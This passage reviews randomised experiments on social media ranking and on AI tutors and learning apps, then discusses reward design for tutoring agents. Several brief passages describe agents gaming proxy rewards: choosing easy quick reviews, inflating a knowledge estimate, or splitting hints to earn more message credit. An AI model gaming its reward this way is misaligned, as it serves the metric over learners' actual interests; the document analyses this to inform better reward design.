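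The researchers' headline estimate is higher. They attribute 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems, and this figure comes from combining the experiment with a model in which habit builds up as follows:

habit next period = ρ × (habit this period + use this period)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of habit that carries over. Temptation makes people act as if each minute were worth more than they had judged beforehand. The researchers assume, conservatively, that the limit tool removes all of this temptation, which cuts use by 22 minutes. Lower use then weakens the habit, which lowers use again, and the total reduction eventually reaches 48 minutes. The experiment measured the first 22 minutes, a fall of 16%. The other 26 are an extrapolation that depends on the researchers' model of demand and habit. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

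People can still be better off with the apps when the unwanted share is 31%. In the two-selves example with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, that share corresponds to a moreishness of about 0.69 and a utility of 2.75, which is below the 5 available without moreishness but still above zero. In dollar terms, the estimated loss is also smaller than the estimated benefit. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the annual loss from self-control problems at $20.3 billion across American social media users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

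The effect also varies widely around the average. By the model's estimate, self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%. This supports the two-selves model's assumption that users can roughly predict their own behaviour, at least for the typical adult.

The bonus for cutting back raised an index of well-being slightly, by 0.09 SD, which the researchers put at 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. Most of the gain came from better concentration and less distraction, and the effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant. The limit tool raised the index by 0.04 SD, which could be due to chance.

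The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their own ideal, so a limit option hidden in a settings menu would probably have a smaller effect. A more basic limitation is that the experiment did not change how content was ranked. The same people reported similar trouble with exercise and unhealthy food, so a gap between intention and behaviour can arise without a recommender. The trial does show that a reward for time spent would count those 22 minutes a day as a success, although the users were willing to pay to be rid of them.

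### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with academics on several large trials. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, and that untrustworthy content rose because Meta's algorithm normally demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

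The experiment had no significant effect on hostility between parties, polarisation over issues or political knowledge. Related trials that removed reshared posts, or cut posts from like-minded sources by a third, had no detectable effect on polarisation either.

Switching an algorithm off can fail to reveal its political effect, because any changes it has already made to whom people follow and what they believe may persist. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, therefore tested switching the algorithm both on and off. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, randomly assigned, and 4,965 of them finished. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations (SD), with asterisks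 marking results significant at the 5% level.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low well-being | +0.03 | +0.01 |

For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion.

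The content of the feeds suggests how this happened. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to it were more likely to end up following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This confirms a suspicion about the Twitter audit, that a chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline once an algorithm has influenced which accounts the user follows.

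A real feed changed what people thought and whom they followed, much as the simulated recommenders changed their users' tastes. These results don't show whether the change harmed users. Engagement rose and well-being stayed about the same, but nobody asked users whether, looking back, they endorsed their new opinions, and some might have said they had learned something.

The evidence for the contrast between the two columns is also weaker than it looks. The left-hand column is based on about 1,200 people who had chosen a chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that such people may react differently to the same posts. The effect also can't be attributed to an engagement reward, because the switch changed the whole product, including the posts shown from accounts that users didn't follow. The researchers note that results like these may depend on the preferences of a platform's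 owner.

### Changing what the feed promotes

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) kept the algorithmic feed but changed the order of its posts. A browser extension identified posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. For about a week, it showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. The main outcome was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reranking changed these ratings by about 2 degrees.

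Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives and followed them for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the five algorithms had won a competition among researchers:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
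- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and moved insults and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties' supporters would find valuable.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests.

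The table gives their effects. The polarisation index combines the gap in warmth towards the two parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. Asterisks mark effects that are significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
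| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

The effect on polarisation is tiny, about 1.5 degrees on the feeling thermometer, compared with a 40-degree gap between people's feelings for their own side and the other. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has widened in America by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of widening. They preregistered ten main outcomes, so one modest result could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction,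 and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size by a related method.

People on these feeds used Facebook and Reddit slightly less and X slightly more. The increase on X was 0.32 minutes a day, about a tenth of the roughly three minutes a day that participants averaged there on their computers. The team doesn't know why X differed, according to *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's plain-language account of the results. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing feed isn't necessarily the best one even for its own business.

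The published totals for time may cover only two of the five algorithms. They match, to within a thousandth of a minute, the figures in the paper's supplement for the two bridging algorithms alone. A simple average of all five rows would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The directions are the same as in the published totals, but the gain on X is less than half as large, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X.

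The trial detected no change in well-being, and an average effect much larger than 0.04 SD in either direction is unlikely. However, users' experience of the platforms got slightly worse. The abstract reports "an increase in reports of negative social media experiences", while the results section reports a fall in an index built from four questions. Two ask about good experiences (a meaningful connection, something useful learned) and two about bad ones (something that affected the user negatively, content that seemed bad for the world). The index could fall because of fewer good experiences or more bad ones, so the fall alone does not establish the increase reported in the abstract.

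The fall in user experience is larger than the fall in polarisation and less likely to be due to chance. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of it. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that posts contradicting people's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones users valued. In their plain-language account, they add that they never properly tested the feeds on users first. The Add News algorithm therefore improved a social outcome but worsened users' experience. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the better design, since it reduced polarisation about as much without significantly worsening user experience.

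The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would cover phones, less polarised people share less polarising posts, and creators would write for the new incentives. The first two reasons seem right, but the creators' response could either strengthen or weaken the effect. When X rewarded replies, creators learned to write posts that drew them, and a classifier that rewards signs of compassion might similarly encourage many creators to feign it.

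### Hiding toxic posts

Stray and colleagues cite experimental evidence that toxic posts attract engagement, so a feed that optimises for engagement is rewarded for showing them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that users felt worse without these posts.

Their extension ran for six weeks on the computers of 664 Facebook, X and Reddit users. For some, it silently hid every post or comment that a classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic. Another group had unaltered feeds, and a third had a similar amount of content hidden at random, to separate the effect of hiding toxic content from the effect of hiding content in general.

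Filtering toxicity raised an index of anxiety and depression symptoms by 0.15 SD. Scores on the standard questionnaires rose by 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1.0 out of 27 for depression. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either measure rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Symptoms were still elevated six weeks after the main survey. Users with the filter were no more likely than others to report a change in their social media experience, so they probably weren't answering to please the researchers.

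The researchers think this happened because toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, more than any other possible cause they examined. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. A user may not enjoy reading a cousin's swearing about the government, but without those posts the user no longer knows what the cousin is angry about. Users also thought slightly less of their own morals relative to other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly.

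One trial of 664 people isn't enough to settle this. The plausible range for the main effect is about 0.05 to 0.25 SD, and small trials that find an effect tend to overstate it. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is a partial check. About 1,400 of its users had an algorithm that demoted toxic posts, and their well-being didn't measurably change. But both results could be right, because that algorithm moved posts down the page without hiding them, and the challenge's survey asked how often people felt cheerful or rested, not about symptoms.

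Even at half the estimated size, the effect would complicate reward design. Like clicks, a toxicity penalty is a proxy for users' welfare, and it can be wrong in different ways. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still favour some intervention, since hate speech harms people other than the reader. They suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to open them, or treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions.

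### A sleep campaign that trained the recommender

In 2022, a platform ran a trial of celebrity clips that told late-night viewers to go to bed, and the clips increased late-night use by nearly 15%. Because the platform ran the trial inside its own recommender, Luo and colleagues could observe how both the recommender and its users responded. Their analysis covers 200,000 people.

The intervention was very small. The platform stopped boosting the reminder clips for each user in the treatment group once one had appeared in their feed, and a typical user is served about 400 videos a day. Only 18% of the treatment group saw a reminder clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole difference in late-night use between the groups, seeing one nearly doubled a person's late-night use that week. Such a large effect is hard to believe for a clip lasting under thirty seconds,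 unless it also changed what the recommender served next.

Treated users' feeds stayed different over the following eight weeks, with about 4% more gaming videos, 2% more anime and about 2% fewer videos on books than the control group's. The largest gains were in categories that fans of celebrity content already tended to see. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Treated users who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the clips were the cause. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted feed doesn't cover, was also unchanged.

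The campaign failed in its stated aim, although Luo and colleagues didn't measure how well people slept. Break reminders and well-being videos that a court or regulator imposes on a feed could fail in the same way as long as the ranker has an engagement reward, unless the platform keeps responses to them out of the ranker's training data.

### How the effects compare

The trial of time limits is the clearest evidence that engagement can diverge from what users value, because people paid to reduce their own use. Add News is weaker evidence of the same divergence, with a small and uncertain rise in use on X and a worse experience across the platforms. Switching on X's algorithm raised engagement without any detectable gain or loss in well-being. The bridging feed that demoted toxic posts shows that hostility can fall while use rises, at least on X. The toxicity filter is evidence that users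 value some of what an engagement reward promotes, in ways a well-meaning designer could miss.

Nearly all the effects on how people feel are small. A gain of 0.09 SD, from cutting use by almost an hour a day, would move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 54th. The estimated gains from the bonus and the limit tool are both a little under 0.02 SD per ten minutes cut from daily use, although the limit tool's effect is uncertain. At that rate, a feed that changed use by 20 seconds a day would alter well-being by less than a thousandth of an SD through the change in time alone, far too little for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to detect. A ranking could still affect people through what it shows them, as the toxicity filter apparently did.

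A small average effect is also compatible with large effects on a few people. A gain of 0.09 SD for everyone produces the same average as a gain of 0.9 SD for one user in ten and none for the rest. The second seems at least as likely, given that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for some people and more than a hundred for others. *Digital Addiction* provides some evidence of this pattern, since both treatments helped more among participants who had scored higher on the addiction questions at the start.

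## Randomised experiments on learning: engagement and practice scores against later tests

The trials of feeds relied largely on what users said about their mood and experience, because researchers can't use an exam to assess time spent on Instagram. For a maths tutoring program or a language app, they can use an outside measure: a test that learners take without the software.

During practice, a learning app can record correct answers, time spent, messages sent and, if it asks for one, a rating. Any of these could serve as its reward. Researchers can randomly assign people to different ways of practising, then check whether the one that scores highest on each reward also produces the best test scores.

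### Practice scores and lasting learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does while practising, from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, measure learning by whether people retain a skill over the long term or can transfer it to new problems. One explanation for the difference between them is that a memory has two strengths. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, describe retrieval strength as how easily something comes to mind now, and storage strength as how well learned and well connected it is. A learner who has just read a Spanish word five times in a row can repeat it immediately but may forget it within days. A quiz during practice mostly measures retrieval strength, so learning should be tested after a delay.

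Some conditions make practice harder but learning more durable. Bjork and Bjork (2011) call these "desirable difficulties". Their examples are spacing out study sessions, mixing topics together, varying the conditions of practice and using tests instead of presentations. They also warn that many difficulties are undesirable, both during the lesson and afterwards. A designer can't fix an app that is too easy by rewarding it for learners' wrong answers, because badly worded exercises also produce wrong answers.

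In 2008, the psychologists Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people six paintings by each of 12 artists. They presented six of the artists one at a time and mixed together the paintings by the other six. Participants then saw new paintings and had to pick the artist from a list. They did better on the artists whose work they had seen mixed, by 0.99 SD, which is a very large effect. Yet even after taking the test, they tended to rate the one-artist-at-a-time order as more effective. An app rewarded for its users' ratings would have chosen the worse order. The experiment tested transfer to new paintings, not how much people remembered weeks later.

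### Two chatbots in Turkish classrooms

The best-known trial of chatbots in schools found a similar gap between practice and learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*). In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

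The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to GPT-4 with an instruction to help with the current problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had the correct solution, a teacher's notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. Scores in the table are out of 100, and each chatbot group's score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that chatbot.

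| | Textbook and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores.

How misleading the practice score is depends on the options available. If a bandit rewarded for that score could choose among all three, it would settle on GPT Tutor, which did no harm. If it could choose only between GPT Base and the textbook, it would pick GPT Base and lower students' exam scores by about five points. Measures of activity also ranked the two chatbots correctly. Students with GPT Tutor sent more messages than those with GPT Base, increasingly so as they got used to it, and spent 13% more time with their chatbot.

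In the chat logs, GPT Base's users mostly pasted in the question or asked for the answer, which may explain why it did harm. GPT Tutor's users did this less, and by the fourth session their most common opening message was their own attempt at the problem. GPT Base's mistakes do not seem to have caused the harm by confusing students. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues did not detect worse results on exam problems when it had tended to make logical errors on the matching practice problems. Students seem to have copied the answers without taking in enough to be misled.

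Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths. The researchers' estimates imply that an error-free GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 points, roughly as much as GPT Tutor did. The corresponding estimate for the exam is a loss of 3.5 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On this evidence, making an answer-giving model more accurate would raise practice scores much further without helping students learn more.

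Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than the control group but did not think they had learned less or performed worse. Those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the control group. Both groups were willing to give up two to four more minutes of exam time than the control group in return for a chatbot's help. A survey at the end of the session would have favoured GPT Tutor and would not have shown that GPT Base lowered exam scores.

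The trial covered one subject in one school. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from the hints and how much from the correct solutions. The exam followed straight after practice, so it measured what students could do without help at that point, not what they would remember a month later. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that they tested one tool with fairly simple instructions, and that long-term learning needs much more work.

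### Classes that taught more and felt worse

Students can also misjudge their learning without a chatbot. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching the same physics to 149 Harvard students. In the lecture version, an experienced instructor explained the material and solved the example problems as smoothly as possible. In the active version, students first tried the problems in small groups while the instructor walked around helping, and then saw the same solutions. Both versions used the same handouts and slides. The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups, and each group had an active class on one topic and a lecture on the other.

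At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials. They scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. They were also more likely after the lecture to say they wished all their physics courses were taught that way.

The researchers think students mistake a fluent explanation for their own understanding, and take the effort of an active class as a sign that they are learning badly. According to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*, students complained in follow-up interviews that the active classes felt disjointed, and they worried that nobody would correct their errors.

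A tutor that received these ratings as its reward would learn to lecture. Adding test scores to the reward helps only if they carry enough weight. Suppose that the reward is:

rating + λ × test score

with both measured in SD. Switching from the lecture to the active class changes the reward by −0.56 + 0.46λ, which is positive only when λ is above about 1.2. A designer who gave ratings and test scores equal weight, which sounds like a fair compromise, would still end up with the lecture.

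However, students' ratings don't always mislead. In another randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They had all finished a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, randomised tutorial groups to an active or a conventional statistics workshop. The active workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but no more satisfaction, although only 39 students filled in the questionnaire. A survey in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* agrees with the Harvard result. In classes with little group work, 77% of students felt they had learned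 a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot. This is only an association, and the classes may have differed in other ways.

When teaching improves, ratings can go down, stay level or go up, apparently depending on who the students are. This makes ratings harder to use than a measure that consistently moves in the wrong direction, which a designer could reverse. The same problem could affect a chatbot trained on its users' approval if some of them want to learn.

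A low rating may also reflect something other than learning, such as how inspiring a class is. Logan McCarty, one of the physics researchers, told The Hechinger Report that he lectures much more in a course meant to inspire students. He compared a lecture to watching Roger Federer, which can get people excited about tennis but won't make them great players. For a student who only wants to be inspired, the lecture's higher rating is the right guide.

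### A maths game that people played longer when it was easier

Unlike the Harvard students, who had to stay until the end of class, players of a free online game can leave whenever they like, and difficulty affects both how fast they learn and how long they stay. In *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (2013), Lomas, Patel and colleagues studied Battleship Numberline, a game in which players hit ships by estimating where numbers fall on a line. If a submarine is at 20 on a line from 0 to 100, the player clicks where 20 should be, and a wider target allows a larger error.

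Game designers and psychologists have long believed that people play most when a game is neither too easy nor too hard. To test this, the researchers randomly varied the game across 10,478 sessions. The table shows the results for three target sizes.

| Error allowed | Shots that hit | Shots per session | Seconds per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 29% | 12.6 | 61 |
| 5% | 43% | 14.6 | 67 |
| 10% | 63% | 17.0 | 72 |

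The easiest targets kept people playing longest. Lomas and colleagues suspected that they hadn't made the game easy enough, so they ran a second experiment of 69,642 sessions, with targets up to 40% of the line and time limits of up to 30 seconds. They expected players to get bored, but engagement kept rising with the success rate.

The researchers then measured learning as the fall in a player's error over the first 30 shots. Players with large targets improved more slowly than players with small ones, possibly because the game showed corrective feedback only after a miss. In the first experiment, players missed 71% of shots with the smallest targets and 37% with the largest.

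Players of the easy version could learn more slowly and still learn as much per session, because they practised more. In the researchers' model, error falls in proportion to the logarithm of the number of shots, so each extra shot helps less than the one before. At the averages in the table, an easy session has 35% more shots than a hard one, but at the same rate of learning it would produce only about 12% more improvement (log 17.0 ÷ log 12.6 ≈ 1.12). So the easy version would teach less per session if it reduced the rate of learning by more than about 11%. If every shot helped equally, that threshold would be 26%.

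The evidence on learning is also weaker than the evidence on engagement. It comes from 1,392 players who took more than 30 shots at decimals, about twice the average session. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a fair comparison within this group, because difficulty influenced who stayed that long. Lomas and colleagues found that the share of weaker players hardly differed between target sizes, which reduces this concern. But they measured accuracy during play, so these are again practice scores, with no later test.

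The second experiment also suggested that variety can increase engagement without making the game easier. Skilled players given 45 different fractions played longer than those given 15 easy ones, although the larger set was harder. Repeating a missed number straight away raised success rates but had little effect on how long people played. If varied practice also helps learning, as Bjork and Bjork's list suggests, optimising a game for playing time might sometimes improve learning too, but Lomas and colleagues didn't test whether the larger set did so here.

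### Trials of AI tutors since 2025

Later trials give a more favourable picture of AI tutors than the Turkish one. The largest, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), gave 2,383 people an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Some had one of 13 AI tutors, some had a human tutor by video call, and a control group watched videos on unrelated subjects. Everyone took a test without help before and after the session.

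The AI tutors raised scores by 6.15 percentage points more than the control videos did, or one and a half to two questions out of 27. Averaged across all the AI tutors, learning gains were within 0.6 points of those from human tutoring, which met the researchers' standard for equivalence. The trial couldn't establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

The result is easier to reconcile with the Turkish trial given their different control groups. The Turkish control group spent the practice period solving the same problems from a textbook, while the GRE control group did nothing relevant to the exam. Northcutt and colleagues had no group that practised alone, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from talking to a tutor and how much from working through problems.

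Other trials used more demanding comparisons:

- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor called Medly with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. Pupils offered Medly scored 13.95 on the post-test, compared with 11.39 for the others, a difference of 0.33 SD.
- The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, gave 165 pupils at five British schools chat-based help. Those whose help came from the AI tutor did at least as well as those with human tutors. Human experts checked every message before sending it, but changed at most a character or two in 76.4% of them.
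- A GPT-4o tutor that chose problems to suit each student raised high-school students' final test scores by 0.15 SD, according to gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations*.

In the GCSE experiment, about 31% of pupils never took the post-test, and more dropped out of the control group (33.2%) than out of the Medly group (27.7%). This could bias the estimate in either direction, depending on who left. If mostly weaker pupils gave up on ordinary revision, the control group's average is too high and Medly did better than estimated.

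Few of these studies checked what people remembered later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) did, using supervised tests in which students of an online maths course could not use AI. The course added questions on earlier topics at random, so its algorithm did not influence which topics it retested. From 2020 to the end of 2025, students gave 6,698 answers to these questions, covering 66 topics. After AI tools became available, students spent less time on practice problems that AI could solve, and later remembered less of the material.

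The tests were supervised, so AI use during them can't have distorted the scores. The study's weakness is that it randomised only the questions, not students' access to AI tools, and much else happened to students between 2020 and 2025. The Turkish trial, which assigned chatbots to classes at random, makes the same explanation more believable, but it can't show how large the loss is after several months.

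### When engagement and learning rise together

An AI tutor at Harvard improved both learning and engagement in an autumn 2023 experiment with fewer than 200 physics students, KQED reported. The students learned more than twice as much, in less time, with the tutor in their rooms as in their usual class, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. The tutor was purpose-built, and the usual class was already designed around active learning, so a passive lecture can't explain the difference.

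The GRE study found a link between engagement and learning within sessions. In maths, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, those who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more problems gained more on the test. These results suggest that rewarding messages would reward something useful, but the researchers didn't randomise how many messages students sent, and keen students may simply write more and learn more. The links were not statistically significant in the verbal section, where students sent fewer, longer messages.

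Experts' opinions were not obviously a better guide to learning than message counts. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 experienced tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and some of the models the experts ranked low still taught as well as human tutors. The researchers suspect that fast replies, and the extra practice that came with them, made up for weaker lesson plans.

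In these maths studies, extra activity mostly meant extra work on problems. The same is true of the Turkish chatbots, where the version that took more time and messages did less damage, and of the online maths course, where time spent and later memory both fell. But in the number-line game, people stayed longer because they were succeeding with less precise answers. Time and messages are probably safer rewards when the learner can add to them only by thinking, but only while the tutor isn't trying to increase them, since a tutor rewarded for each message could split each hint into three.

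### Streaks, reminders and learners who leave

Language apps depend on people coming back, and many track streaks, the number of days in a row someone has practised. Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, found in seven studies that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if their behaviour had been the same. A streak can therefore discourage people as well as encourage them, and missing one day may lead someone to skip later lessons too.

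Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, used a bandit algorithm to choose the wording of daily reminders from the language app Duolingo. The algorithm accounted for messages losing their effect with repetition. Compared with an already well-tuned system, it increased daily users by 0.5% and the share of new users who stayed by 2%.

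Neither study tested whether anyone learned more of a language. An extra day of practice probably teaches something, and spreading practice over many days is one of Bjork and Bjork's desirable difficulties, so a reminder may do more good than adding the same number of minutes to one long session. But a learner who only wants to save a streak can pick the shortest, easiest lesson, and a system rewarded for daily use gets full credit for it.

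People who delete an app learn nothing more from it, so a designer who cares only about test scores still has a reason to care about engagement. Educational psychologists have begun to look for ways to combine engagement with higher test scores, and a 2023 review by de Bruin and colleagues sets out an agenda for helping learners start and persist when effective study feels hard. Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard recommend explaining to students early in the course why the harder class works better.

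The classroom trials probably understate how much this matters. Turkish students using GPT Tutor couldn't open another website when it didn't give them the answer, because a teacher and an assistant were watching. At home, they could switch to an ordinary chatbot in a few seconds. A tutor that protects learning in a supervised classroom might therefore do little to protect it at home, unless students have some reason to keep using it.

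## Tutoring agents rewarded for learning

Practice scores and ratings can rise without students learning more, so a designer might prefer to reward a tutoring agent for how much students learn. This is difficult because the agent chooses a question or a hint every minute or so, while the result that matters may be an exam several weeks away. A reward given soon after each choice carries little information about the exam result, but if the agent is rewarded only after the exam, it is hard to tell how much any single hint helped.

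### Five possible rewards

A designer can choose among at least five rewards. In the list, K is the tutor's estimate of the share of the material the learner knows.

- Next answer correct: 1 if the learner's next answer is right, 0 if it is wrong.
- Lesson completed: 1 if the learner finishes, 0 if not.
- Learning gain: test score after the course − test score before it.
- Progress per step: K after the step − K before it.
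- Delayed recall: the share of the material that the learner can still recall a set number of days after the last lesson.

An app can collect the first two without any tests. Measuring learning gain takes two tests, and measuring delayed recall requires learners to come back, which the least motivated may not do. Progress per step is appealing as a compromise because it is available immediately and adds up to the whole gain. If K goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, the steps earn 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 0.7. However, K is an estimate, so an agent rewarded for raising it will also be rewarded for any exercise that raises K by more than the learner has learned.

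### One word, two review schedules

An example with a single vocabulary word shows how far these rewards can disagree. Suppose that the chance of recalling the word falls with time since the last review:

recall = 2^(−delay/half-life)

The half-life is the time it takes for the chance of recall to fall to 50%. It starts at 2 days, and each review lengthens it by a factor invented for this example. On a quick schedule, the app asks again after 0.1 day (2.4 hours). The learner is right about 97% of the time, and each review multiplies the half-life by 1.1. On a spaced schedule, the app waits one full half-life before each review. The learner is right only 50% of the time, but each review doubles the half-life. The table compares the two schedules after five reviews.

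| | Quick schedule | Spaced schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct answers in five reviews | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Lesson completed | yes | yes |
| Recall straight after the last review | 100% | 100% |
| Half-life after the last review | 3.2 days | 64 days |
| Recall 30 days after the last review | 0.2% | 72% |

An agent rewarded for correct answers would choose the quick schedule, which earns almost twice as much and leaves the learner with next to nothing a month later. A reward for finishing is the same for both. So, less obviously, is a learning gain from a test at the end of the lesson, because in this model every word is perfectly fresh straight after a review. Only delayed recall, or a measure of progress that tracks the half-life, favours the spaced schedule. (The quiz-heavy simulated tutor that cut back on reviews had a learner whose half-life was, in effect, infinite.)

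The example is greatly simplified. The quick schedule takes half a day and the spaced one takes 62 days, so the two learners are tested at very different dates. If both instead take an exam 30 days after first seeing the word, the spaced learner has time for only three reviews, and recall is 50% with the spaced schedule and 0.2% with the quick one.

The example also assumes that a failed attempt strengthens memory as much as a successful one. If only successes doubled the half-life and failures left it unchanged, average recall 30 days after five spaced reviews would drop from 72% to about 21%. The factor of 1.1 can't stay fixed indefinitely either, because fifty quick reviews in five days would then produce an implausible half-life of 235 days. The spaced schedule still does better under each of these changes, but the margin depends heavily on assumptions about memory. The example also ignores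 learners who delete the app because they get half the answers wrong.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

A designer who settles on a late reward, such as an exam score, still has to train an agent that receives one number for dozens of choices. Extra rewards along the way can speed this up, but they can also distract the agent from the exam. A bonus of the following form avoids the distraction:

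bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, is any score for the learner's current state, such as the estimate K. The potential must be zero once the course is over, however it ends.

Take γ = 1 and a learner whose K goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.9, after which the course ends. The bonuses are +0.3, +0.4 and −0.9, which add up to −0.2. With a worse tutor, K might go from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.6, for bonuses of +0.1, +0.3 and −0.6, and again a total of −0.2. With discounting, the sum over the course is:

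[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every term cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The bonus therefore adds the same constant to every policy's total reward and doesn't change which policy is best. During training, however, it gives the agent immediate feedback on which exercises raised K. Without the deduction at the end, the bonuses would add up to the estimated gain, and the agent would again be rewarded for inflating the estimate.

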